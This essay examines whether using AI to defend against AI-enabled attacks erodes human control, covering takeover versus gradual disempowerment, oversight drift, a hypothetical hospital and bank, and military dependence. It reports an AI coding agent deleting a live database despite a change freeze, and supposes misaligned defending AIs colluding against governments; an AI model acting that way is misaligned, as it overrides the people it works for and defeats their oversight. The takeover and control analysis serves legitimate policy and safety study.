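# Using AI to defend against AI, and what it does to human control

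## The claim that defending with AI costs people control

Organisations have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to protect themselves against harm that other AI systems cause or make easier. Security teams use AI agents, programs built on a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions, to hunt for intruders in computer networks. AI companies use one model to monitor another's actions or reasoning and flag whatever looks wrong. Armed forces are adopting AI advisers for combat decisions. Supporters generally argue that people are too slow or too few to do the work themselves. Critics reply that people give up some control with every task they hand over in the name of safety, and that they may not get it back.

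### Two dangers and one measure

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control against human wishes, by force, hacking or deception. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales emphasizes AI systems "actively seizing power". He sets aside the possibility that people use AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or steer.

Gradual disempowerment is closer to what Bales sets aside. In this scenario, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, and they gradually lose influence over each without any AI seizing power. Jan Kulveit and co-authors argued for this risk in a 2025 paper, on the grounds that these institutions have served people largely because they needed people to run them.

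Bales also separates three conditions that are often grouped together as "disempowerment". Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of what people need to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. A takeover could bring all three at once. The gradual route requires only disenfranchisement. People could stay fed, housed and unthreatened while having no part in the decisions that shape their society.

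A single measure can reduce one of the two dangers while increasing the other. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra compares defending with AI to police needing cars because criminals have them. AI can now discover vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker misuse software) so fast that developers need AI to find and patch them in time. She expects the pattern to spread. Auditors may need AI to catch AI-run fraud, readers may need it to filter AI-written propaganda, and the police may need it to stop killer drones. Each of these defences blocks a route that a hostile AI could use. But these jobs are also parts of the economy, culture and the state, and in each of them AI takes over work that keeps people informed and in charge.

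Defending with AI may not even reduce the risk of takeover. If the defending systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals nobody intended, the defence gives them power they could use to take over. Cotra imagines the AI systems that run the American and Chinese militaries cooperating against both governments. She thinks the position would be precarious even without misalignment, because if one company got far enough ahead of its rivals, everyone could end up relying on its AI to protect them from its AI.

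That last case bears on a dispute about whether gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical online essay, the convincing accounts of it either depend on misalignment or end with a few people holding power, and the idea is more useful for understanding those risks than as a risk of its own. If so, the main concern in automated defence is who owns the defender, though the loss of control for everybody else looks much the same either way.

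Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, divides the larger problem into two phases in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. In Phase 1, people must solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), prevent catastrophic misuse and avoid related failures, or they lose. If they succeed, they enter Phase 2, in which AI is better than people at nearly everything, by a growing margin, and people must still keep effective control over the future. He is pessimistic because he thinks those who hand more decisions to AI will outcompete those who hand over fewer, so even obedient systems will end up running things. He adds that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

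Automated defence complicates this scheme because the authority people give it to win Phase 1 is still there when Phase 2 begins. Winning Phase 1 this way could therefore cause them to lose Phase 2.

### Three premises

The claim that defending with AI costs people control needs three things to be true:

1. AI-enabled threats outrun human defenders.
2. Defence therefore needs delegated judgement, and faster tools are not enough.
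3. Judgement, once delegated, does not come back.

Delegated judgement here means that an AI system decides what counts as a threat, or what to do about it, and acts before a person has reviewed the decision. A smoke alarm does not do this, and neither does a program that blocks addresses a person has listed.

Most of the evidence on speed comes from cyber attacks. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for an autonomous network defender, cites an average breakout time of 29 minutes and a fastest of 27 seconds. Breakout time is the interval between an intruder's first access to a network and the first move to another machine in it. The paper also cites an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which an AI system did 80–90% of the work against about thirty targets and people stepped in at only four to six decision points.

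Half an hour gives an analyst on duty enough time to respond, but 27 seconds is barely enough to read the alert. So the premise holds for the fastest attacks, and for the rest it depends partly on staffing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of catastrophic risks, takes a similarly qualified position. It says that some automated operations outpace human deliberation, and that whether automation helps security depends on the abilities of both sides and how the systems fit together.

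Boboila and colleagues think speed is only part of the problem. Software already raises alerts around the clock, and other software carries out scripted responses, but analysts still decide which alerts are real and what to do about them. BlueSTAR automates those decisions in two layers: fixed rules that people wrote beforehand, and a language model that weighs evidence from many machines over time and picks from a fixed set of actions.

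The team tested the system against seven kinds of attack on live test networks. In one attack, the traces were too noisy for any fixed threshold. The rules alone lost all five of the test's "mission flags", but the defender kept all five when the model was added. In another, the attacker kept returning with a stolen credential. The rules alone kept ending the session, while the full system moved on to restricting the credential itself.

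This is good evidence that a model's judgement adds something that rules lack, at least against attackers who do not adapt to the defence, since the team left out those who do. It is weaker evidence that the model must act without human review, because both results come from comparing rules alone with rules plus a model. They don't show how well an analyst would do with the same model as an adviser. The designers also keep some decisions for people. They argue that no autonomous system can safely reset the main administrator's password during an attack, because there is no reliable way to list every place on the network that stores the old one.

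Views of what AI can do unsupervised also become outdated quickly. In June 2025 *Cybersecurity AI*, a critique of the word "autonomous", cited XBOW, a bug-hunting system whose makers advertised it as needing no human input even though people checked its 1,060 findings. Two months later the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, which barred human help. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* by the computer scientist Mohamed Chahine Ghanem (2026). Mistakes in a contest do less harm than mistakes in live systems, where a bad patch could take a hospital offline.

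People who oversee AI systems face a version of the same choice. AI companies plan to use AI in their own safety work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, Cotra says that checking everything slows this work down, and that not checking gives the AI the power to take over.

The premise that judgement does not come back is the hardest to establish. A person **in the loop** approves each action, a person **on the loop** can watch and veto, and a person **out of the loop** does neither and at best reads a summary afterwards. Ghanem describes a drift from in the loop to out of the loop, with two causes. First, people who supervise a system that is usually right stop checking it properly. This happens even to experts, and training does little to fix it. Second, when a machine can act in seconds, an approval step slows it down, so organisations remove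 the step. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes similar pressure in war, where commanders who struggle to keep pace delegate more to systems that were introduced to advise them.

Ghanem's article is conceptual and reports no new experiment, and a drift in one direction does not prove that nobody can reverse it. In one of his own examples, a vendor took authority back from an AI agent. During a trial of the vendor's AI coding platform in 2025, an agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating live data from development work and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot act. Presumably it could do this because little depended on the agent's freedom to act. The premise is incomplete without an explanation of why taking authority back becomes difficult.

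### An invented hospital

A hypothetical hospital has 3,000 devices on its network, from office computers to drug pumps, and two security analysts on duty every night.

In the first year, the hospital buys an AI agent that only flags suspicious machines. Instead of going through thousands of raw alerts, the analysts read a ranked list of thirty. Anyone who disagrees with a flag can ignore it. If the hospital switched the agent off, the analysts would go back to the old queue that same evening and work more slowly.

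Next the hospital keeps analysts in the loop by letting the agent isolate a machine, or cut it off from the network, only after an analyst approves. Containment now takes two minutes instead of twenty. An analyst can still ring the ward, learn that the machine controls a patient's drug pump, and refuse. Without the agent, the team would isolate machines by hand, which everyone on it knows how to do. But after a few hundred sound recommendations, the analysts approve each one in about four seconds and no longer ring the ward. To prevent this, Ghanem would have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

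Then one night an intruder reaches a second machine before the analyst has opened the approval request, and the hospital drops the approval step. Isolation now takes seconds, which would probably have stopped that intruder. The analysts are now "on the loop", meaning they can still object, but mostly by undoing what the agent has already done. The first person to notice a mistake may be a nurse whose screen has gone dead. Ghanem's framework permits isolation without approval only where the organisation has tested automatic restoration. Even then, restoring the connection can't undo an hour's delay to a blood result. Switching the agent off would bring back the delay that the intruder exploited, and the manager who did it would have to answer for the next attack.

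In the last step, the hospital stops staffing the night shift, because its analysts have little left to do, and spends the money on nurses. From ten at night until seven in the morning, the agent now works with people out of the loop. A doctor whose machine it isolates at three in the morning can only leave a message. The hospital still has the legal right to switch the agent off, but doing so would leave it undefended at night for the six months it takes to recruit and train a new shift. The remaining analysts have not isolated a machine by hand for two years.

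This is **dependence**, where switching a system off would harm its users more than they can bear, even if they have the legal right to do so. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks in critical infrastructure, draws the same distinction between nominal authority and effective control during an incident.

The agent in the story never took over or disobeyed, and the hospital ended up safer from intruders than it was at the start. Its managers could defend each decision when they made it. A decision about staffing did the most to make the arrangement hard to undo, and a committee that reviewed only the agent's permissions would have missed it.

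### Where the four positions part

Those who favour automated defence accept that attacks move too fast for people to handle and that some judgement has to go to machines, but they deny that this must be permanent. They can use Ghanem's pre-authorised "action envelope", in which an accountable person decides in advance which actions the machine may take at speed. These actions must all be reversible on a timescale the organisation can tolerate. Any other action needs approval or is off limits. In the hospital, they would have let the agent isolate machines on its own and kept a night shift with regular practice as the fallback for when the agent is withdrawn.

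People who think defending with AI is how control is lost accept all three premises. They start worrying when the hospital buys the flagging tool. An envelope does not reassure them, because they think the competition that led the hospital to draw one will also push the hospital to widen it.

Another camp agrees that attacks are fast but denies that defenders must therefore delegate judgement. It favours defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect more than they help attackers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a version called d/acc, in which defence must also be decentralised and democratic. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, for example, provides protection at any hour without making any decisions. This camp would have separated the hospital's pumps from its office computers, so that an attacker with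 a stolen password could not reach anything important. Neither defence hands over judgement, so people would not need to recover it later.

Finally, some would hand defence to AI systems that people can trust. They accept that attacks are fast and that defence must be delegated, and can even accept that the delegation is permanent, but they deny that people thereby lose what matters. Their view depends on the quality of the defender. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, which classifies possible defences, says that stopping a hostile AI after its release may depend on having a comparably powerful one that is "intent-aligned", which roughly means that it tries to do what its users want. If the hospital's agent were like that, the empty night shift would be no great loss. Mowshowitz's Phase 2 directly challenges this view because it begins after alignment has worked.

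## The case for automated defence

Supporters of automated defence think of an intrusion as a race. An intruder who gets into one machine usually has to reach others before doing serious damage, so a defender who cuts off the first machine soon enough has contained the attack. The defender wins when:

**detection time + decision time + action time < breakout time**

Detection time runs from the intruder's first access to the alert. Decision time is how long it takes to choose a response, and action time is how long the response takes to work. Defenders can also lengthen the breakout time by dividing a network into parts that are hard to move between, but the case for automation rests on shortening the detection, decision and action times.

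### Where a person fits in the race

The 29-minute average and the 27-second record both come from the security company CrowdStrike (2026). The average covers only intrusions by criminals in 2025, so it leaves out state spies. Criminals moved 65% faster that year than in 2024. Another security company, ReliaQuest, found an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four minutes, according to SecurityBrief UK.

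An automated attack can succeed before a slow approval process is finished. In *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight*, Medairy and Turner (2026) describe a simulation by their employer, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The automated attacker took six minutes to take over the whole domain, the system that governs accounts and machines across the network. A traditional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval. That is 16 minutes longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes, and the team had still not acted against the intruder.

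But the 45 minutes went on a chain of people, and a single analyst with the authority to act would be much faster. Suppose that detection takes two minutes and isolating the machine takes one. The time left for a decision then depends on the intruder:

| Intrusion | Breakout time | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| ReliaQuest's average | 34 minutes | 31 minutes |
| CrowdStrike's average | 29 minutes | 26 minutes |
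| ReliaQuest's fastest | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| CrowdStrike's fastest | 27 seconds | none |

The hypothetical hospital's two-minute approval would be quick enough for both averages but too slow for both of the fastest cases. In the 27-second case, removing the analyst wouldn't help, because detection and isolation alone take too long. Before dropping the approval step, the hospital would also need to know how many intrusions would be too fast for its analysts, which it can't work out from an average and a minimum.

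ReliaQuest says its customers contain a threat in four minutes on average with AI agents, compared with 16 hours by hand. If so, the typical automated defence is half an hour faster than the typical intruder, but only as fast as the fastest one.

Some attacks have no breakout. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an employee's account. The account already gave access to the company's online services, so the group didn't need to move to another machine. In such a case, defenders have to act before the data is stolen. Medairy and Turner cite a finding by Palo Alto Networks, another security company, that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 1.2 hours, down from 4.8 a year earlier.

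Evidence from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, counts against this argument. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before being noticed, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Removing a 45-minute approval makes little difference to a defender who takes two weeks to detect the intruder. Clients tend to call Mandiant after an incident, so its cases probably overstate how long detection usually takes. Still, they suggest that many organisations would gain more from detecting intruders sooner than from approving responses faster. An AI tool can help with detection while people keep every decision about the response.

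Kutscher also writes that Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, and that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and then pass the access to another group. He reports that the median time before that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools in advance. This is a different measure from breakout time, but the faster handover removes a pause in which defenders could have dealt with a minor-looking alert.

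Supporters also argue that defenders have too much data to review by hand, even when attackers are slow. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting team collects 7 trillion events a day from its customers' systems, which software reduces to 14 million leads. The team sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. CrowdStrike calls manual review at this scale unfeasible, and it's hard to disagree. Its human hunters investigate the leads that the software ranks highly. If nobody looks at a low-ranked lead, the ranking has in effect determined that it wasn't a threat, so the volume of data forces defenders to delegate some judgement to software.

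### What attacking AI can do alone

The breakout figures mix attacks that used AI with attacks that didn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no security product to sell, tests what AI models can do on their own. It built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

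In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run. Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, so some of Mythos Preview's improvement could be luck. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on industrial equipment that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

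AISI also measured progress on shorter tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above that trend.

The companies that make these models can monitor customers and ban those who misuse them. They can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If that gap held, an open model would match April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though AISI warns that the gap may not predict whether open models can make so large a jump. Running them is also cheap. One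 long attempt at The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI had tested, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

None of this shows that AI attackers would outpace a network's defenders. In AISI's tests, the attackers start with access to an undefended network and aren't penalised for setting off alarms, so the tests don't measure the defenders' response time, which the response-time condition requires. AISI also plots the models' progress against the amount of text they process rather than time, so the results don't give a breakout time either. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that sceptics also point to GPT-5.5, which performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and whose launch didn't lead to a catastrophe.

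The tests do support the worry about the number of attacks. An attacker who can run a 20-hour operation without skilled staff, for the price of a meal, can run hundreds of them. A security team sized for a time when skilled attackers were scarce would then face more attacks than it could handle, even if each one were no faster than before.

### What defending AI can do

Defenders can use the same skills on their own software. The AI Cyber Challenge suggested that this can be cheap. The finalists' systems cost an average of about $152 per task, according to DARPA. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, in open-source code of the kind that many organisations depend on.

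Companies have since done similar work on software in everyday use. Medairy and Turner report that Microsoft used AI to find and patch more than 500 vulnerabilities within a few months of 2026, and that Anthropic's Project Glasswing found about 10,000 serious ones in its first month. Medairy and Turner think defenders should have an advantage because they know their own systems better than an intruder does, but that many organisations waste it because their knowledge is split between departments and nobody can use it quickly.

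This is the most encouraging evidence for AI in defence, but it is weak evidence for letting AI act without review. A patch fixes a flaw before an attack, when someone often has time to read it, though how much time is disputed. CrowdStrike reported in August that, in the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed of flaws with publicly available attack code came within 48 hours of the code's release. Medairy and Turner say a typical firm may take 10 to 14 days to patch. Kutscher estimates that, on average, attackers exploited a vulnerability seven days before the patch came out. Faster patching can't help during those seven days. A defender has to notice the intruder and contain the damage, so supporters also want automation inside the network.

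### Approval in advance

Medairy and Turner propose that people decide how to respond before an attack begins. Legal staff, managers and security staff would agree which responses are acceptable and under what conditions, then rehearse them in simulated attacks at AI speed. They would sort the responses by risk. Software could quarantine a suspicious file by itself, but would need one person's confirmation to revoke someone's login credentials. People would still make the high-risk decisions, following a script they wrote beforehand.

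By contrast, in the earlier Booz Allen report that ExecutiveBiz summarised, software would isolate machines, block traffic and revoke suspicious access automatically within set thresholds, while people concentrated on complex investigations and strategy. Whether software may revoke credentials without confirmation matters in cases like the five-minute data theft. Revoking the stolen login would have stopped that theft, but if a person has to confirm it, the response works only if someone is awake and looking at the screen. However, software that revokes logins freely could lock a surgeon out of a patient's records.

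Security teams have traditionally investigated an intrusion before deciding what to do. Booz Allen says in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity* that at AI speed there isn't time for this. Organisations therefore have to decide in advance how much disruption they will tolerate. In practice, that means accepting a number of false alarms, each of which cuts off an employee who did nothing wrong.

Joe Slowik of Dataminr, a company that sells real-time alerts, told a security conference in June 2026 that defence which relies only on people is "doomed to fail", according to Infosecurity Magazine. He proposed that AI agents gather what is known about a new vulnerability, work out which parts of the network it threatens and suggest protections, while people still decide what to do. He gave the example of React2Shell, a vulnerability that attackers exploited within hours, whereas a team without AI might have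 needed days to write its report. His argument supports using AI to work faster, but it doesn't establish that AI must make the decisions.

Almost everyone making this case has a commercial interest in it. Booz Allen ran its simulation as research for one of its own products, Vellox Striker. CrowdStrike sells a defence platform, and ReliaQuest sells the kind of AI agents that it credits with four-minute containment. The breakout figures may still be right, and it's reassuring that two competitors arrived at similar averages. The comparisons with human teams deserve more suspicion, because the vendor chooses the human team, and one with a 45-minute approval chain is easy to beat. By contrast, Mandiant, which reported longer dwell times, declined to blame AI for the breaches of 2025, even though it would profit from alarm about AI.

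Potential customers are less sure than the sellers. In April 2026, Booz Allen surveyed more than 100 people involved in IT and security decisions in the US federal government. Only 36% thought AI defences could keep pace with AI attacks, and half didn't know. Asked what was holding their agencies back, 52% pointed to the reliability and accuracy of the tools.

### The reply to the charge of lost control

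Supporters don't accept that acting without approval means acting without control. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* sets four conditions for trusting an automated defender: context, constraint, reversibility and transparency. (The slogan in the title belongs to Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, according to EM360Tech.)

Context means that the defender has information about what a machine does and what depends on it, so the hospital's agent would recognise a computer that runs a drug pump. Constraint means that the agent starts with a few narrow powers and gains more as it proves reliable. Reversibility means that staff can quickly undo anything it does. Transparency means that the agent must show its reasons as well as its actions, so that people can tell whether it had good grounds for isolating a machine or was right by luck.

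Computer Weekly also argues that a disengaged analyst who approves automated decisions without knowing the context isn't providing oversight and may be a liability. I think this is the supporters' best argument.

 

The hospital's analysts were still in the loop, but they were approving each isolation in four seconds and no longer controlled anything. A manager who spends a week with nurses and technicians deciding which machines the agent may act on has more influence over what happens overnight than an analyst who clicks "approve" two hundred times.

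These conditions are hard to meet, though, and supporters' own accounts suggest that many organisations fail the first. Computer Weekly describes fragmented data and unmanaged devices, and warns that automation without a clear view of the network becomes "automated guesswork". Medairy and Turner find the same gaps. Reversibility is also limited, because staff can only roll back a mistake that somebody has noticed, and automation is meant to remove the need for anyone to watch.

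### When the limits keep widening

An agent that isolates computers within limits people have set is still exercising delegated judgement, however carefully they drew those limits. Medairy and Turner write that when an agent recommends containment, "the decision has already been made", but people have made only a general decision. A hospital committee, for example, may decide that an agent can isolate office computers at night without asking. The agent then decides whether the computer in room 14 is in an intruder's hands.

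Advance approval therefore lets people control what kinds of harm the agent can do, as long as the limit stays where they set it. Computer Weekly advises loosening the limit, because its condition that agents be constrained includes expanding their powers as confidence grows. Supporters are therefore planning the same expansion that their critics fear. The expansion isn't inevitable, since Booz Allen's later article called for human confirmation before a step that its earlier report would have automated. But that is a change in a consultant's advice, and customers under attack may behave differently.

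Suppose the committee starts with 2,000 office computers. After a year the log shows 400 isolations and four complaints, so the committee adds the computers on the wards. A year later it adds the drug pumps. The members vote each time, so formally every limit is a human decision.

How much the committee's vote means depends partly on that log. If nobody investigated the 396 isolations that drew no complaint, the committee is treating the agent's own verdicts as proof of its accuracy, and the true error rate could be far above 1%. A good record with office computers also reveals little about pumps, where a wrong isolation does a different kind of harm. The vote also means little if the committee can't do without the agent. Once attackers are faster than any analyst on duty, a committee that votes no has to say who will do the work instead.

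The limits remain human decisions if the committee could refuse to widen them and would find out when it should. To find out, staff could investigate one isolation in twenty, chosen at random, or twenty a year, along with a sample of the alerts the agent dismissed. This takes fairly little work. To make sure it can refuse, the committee could give every limit an end date, so that the agent loses the power unless the members vote to renew it. This takes much more work, because someone has to be there to isolate machines by hand on the day a limit lapses.

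## The case that defence is how control is lost

A hospital that keeps staff who can isolate machines by hand pays for them every year, but benefits only if it has to withdraw its AI agent. Critics of automated defence expect most organisations to stop paying for such staff. By the time those organisations wanted to take back the decisions they had delegated to AI, they would have nobody left who could make them.

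Their argument rests on a broader one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, about why institutions serve people at all.

### Being needed

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though never completely and not always justly. They see two reasons for this. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people to run them. A government that lets its taxpayers, clerks and soldiers starve soon loses its revenue, administration and army. People tend to overlook the second reason because every society so far has needed people to run its institutions.

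If AI does the work instead, both reasons weaken. Strikers have no leverage over an employer who doesn't need them, and people without wages have less to spend. AI can also help institutions that already profit from harming people do so more efficiently. The damage spreads, because wealth buys political influence, which brings in more wealth. Eventually people can't control resources or affect what happens, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

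Some of the evidence comes from "rentier states", whose governments live on oil or similar income instead of taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, made the point in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Norway is one exception. It has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil, and perhaps because it still needs its people to work and pay tax. No state has ever been able to do without its people, so the argument goes beyond any case on record.

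One objection to the claim that AI will remove the need for people is that they still run their institutions after two centuries of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. Somebody using a calculator still has to know which sum to do, but AI could eventually do that as well as the arithmetic. The researchers also sketch a simple model in which wages rise while automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. If the model is right, a long run of good results would not rule out a later collapse.

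The model is an illustration, not a forecast, and the reply holds only if AI can match people at nearly everything. Network defence still has exceptions, such as the administrator's password reset, which BlueSTAR's designers leave to people. The objection will weaken as these exceptions become fewer.

### Why holding back is hard

Kulveit and colleagues think that organisations that keep their people despite the disadvantages will lose out to those that don't. A company that insists on close human oversight will make decisions more slowly than its rivals. A country that relies on people for its defence will be weaker than one that gives more power to AI. Militaries will be especially tempted to adopt AI early because of the advantages of moving first.

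Competitive pressure to automate is probably stronger in defence than in commerce. A firm that is slow to automate its accounts loses some profit each year and has time to reconsider, but one that is slow to automate its security can lose its data in one night. Attackers can also look for the firms that are slowest to defend themselves.

People may start to lose control while every job still has a person in it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use language models, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work moves away from what people want even though people are still doing it. The hospital reached this stage when its analysts began approving isolations in four seconds.

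Expectations speed this up because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, even before it can. A student who thinks agents will run every night shift by the time she graduates will train for something else. If the hospital later wants people to run the night shift again, it will have fewer to hire.

Critics doubt that people would let this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) disputes the premise that those who resist will lose. He objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, whereas real societies argue, organise and push back, and conflict over AI could slow the trend, split it or reverse it. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

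Kulveit and colleagues anticipated a simpler version of this objection, and they answer that the means of resistance would themselves come under pressure. Voters might use the state to protect human jobs, but the companies that gain from automation could spend their growing wealth on lobbying the state and shaping public opinion. Limiting AI also means giving up some of its benefits, and the more benefits a rule gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it. A country that limits AI alone may preserve its citizens' influence while losing power to countries that don't. They therefore expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps. Duvenaud predicts that politicians will keep promising to have humans in the loop, but that competition will prevent them from doing so.

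Jedlička is right that this leaves out how a backlash might unfold. But he shows only that events could take different paths, some of which lead to faster automation. One of his examples is a bank that fails because its depositors believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, a government that believes a rival has automated its defences may automate its own, which gives the rival a reason to automate even if it had not done so before.

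A backlash also needs an event to provoke it. When an AI agent deleted a live database in 2025, the damage was sudden and obvious, and the vendor then restricted the agent. A hospital that becomes a little safer each year while gradually cutting its night shift has no comparable event. Kulveit and colleagues want people to measure this kind of gradual change, including AI's role in security forces, but they admit there is often no outside reference point for doing so.

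*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful about the slow pace. It argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it, and that with AI's help they can respond better later than they could today. That works if waiting doesn't make the response harder. In the hospital it did, because each step was harder to undo than the one before.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Governments hold power through police forces, intelligence services and armies, which are made up of people. Kulveit and colleagues say this limits governments in two ways. A government that harms the communities its soldiers come from risks a coup, or a revolt that the soldiers refuse to put down. Soldiers and officials can also refuse particular orders. AI could weaken both checks by letting a government carry out surveillance and fight with far fewer people. It could also help governments predict protests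 and shut them down before they have any effect. Officials may like relying less on people, since AI systems that stay under control don't build their own power bases.

Cyber defence can be misused too, though it looks harmless by comparison, because the power to isolate infected machines can also be used on healthy ones. Suppose that a week before an election, a minister tells the national cyber agency to treat the opposition party's computers as infected. Human analysts could refuse, stall or tell a journalist. An agent that does whatever its operator asks would disconnect the computers in seconds, and the log would show a routine containment.

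This part of the argument doesn't depend on misaligned AI and is most convincing when the AI is perfectly obedient. A measure that makes defenders obey their operators more reliably could therefore lower the risk of takeover and still remove a check on government. How much that check is worth is disputable, because soldiers have often fired on crowds when ordered to. Somebody also still gives the orders, so the result may be the concentration of power that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes rather than everyone losing control.

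Duvenaud adds that mass unemployment would give states a motive to restrict freedoms. If 30% or 40% of people had no work, he argues, they would have so much time to protest that a state could not tolerate the freedoms it allows today. The state would also no longer need people to move around freely to do their jobs.

### Shifted burdens

When an institution stops serving people, they often turn to another to restrain it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this can backfire by shifting the burden to the second institution. In their main example, AI takes over most work and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI profits. This makes up for lost wages, but people now depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. It therefore has less reason to care what they want and more leverage over them. The state similarly gains power over what the public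 sees if it regulates culture to protect people from harmful AI-made content.

Kulveit and colleagues write here about the state, the economy and culture. Their point seems to apply to AI defenders too, though they do not say so. In an imaginary country, for example, banks face waves of AI-run fraud.

At first, each bank has a fraud team, a daily limit on transfers and a one-day delay on large payments to new accounts. Fraudsters then use AI to get past the teams. The banks jointly hire a company whose AI agent watches every payment in the country and freezes suspicious accounts within seconds, and losses fall sharply.

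Over the next five years, the banks close their fraud teams. Customers complain about the one-day delay, so the banks drop it and raise the transfer limits too, since the agent catches most fraud anyway. The fraudsters still in business have learned to get past the agent. Switching it off would now leave the country worse off than before it had the agent, because it would face better fraudsters with fewer staff and without the crude limits that used to cap its losses.

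Then the regulator discovers that the agent freezes immigrants' accounts far more often than anyone else's. It orders a fix. The company replies that the fix would let fraud through, and nobody outside the company can check whether that's true. The regulator can legally end the contract but can't credibly threaten to. The country now has to restrain the agent it hired to restrain the fraudsters' AI, and it has less leverage over the agent than it used to have over the banks.

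This case doesn't fully match the original example, in which people lose leverage and the state gains it. If an agent simply follows instructions, the leverage goes to whoever runs it, which here is the company. Only a misaligned agent might use the leverage for its own ends.

The banks could also have kept the transfer limits, which would have made a week without the agent expensive but bearable. A second AI agent to check the first would have helped less, because the regulator would then have depended on the checker.

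Even this degree of dependence falls short of permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses that term only for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost every realistic way to regain it. The imaginary country could rebuild its fraud teams over a few years if it accepted heavy losses in the meantime, but a country at risk of invasion might not survive that long.

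### Armies that can't give it up

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that dependence on AI becomes inescapable in national defence. Dan Hendrycks is an AI-safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They describe an "erosion of control" that starts when AI sets the pace of work and people need more AI to keep up. Later, essential infrastructure and markets become so entangled with AI that removing it would risk collapse, and people lose the skills to take over. Governments also can't remove AI from their armed forces without endangering the nation, because a modern force without it would be no match for one that had it. As in the hospital, people give up authority through small decisions that each save time or money.

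AI infrastructure has been compared to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without doing immense harm. The comparison is less alarming than intended. Everyone depends on the grid, but hardly anyone thinks it has taken over, because engineers understand it and it doesn't judge who should have electricity. An automated defence is dangerous when people depend on it and also let it decide who counts as an enemy.

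The passage is short and gives no example of an army that tried to remove AI and failed. It carries some weight because Hendrycks and colleagues do not oppose military AI. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into command and control. They seem to think dependence is worth accepting to avoid falling behind. They also call human control over such systems a "wicked problem", meaning one that needs constant attention and has no final solution.

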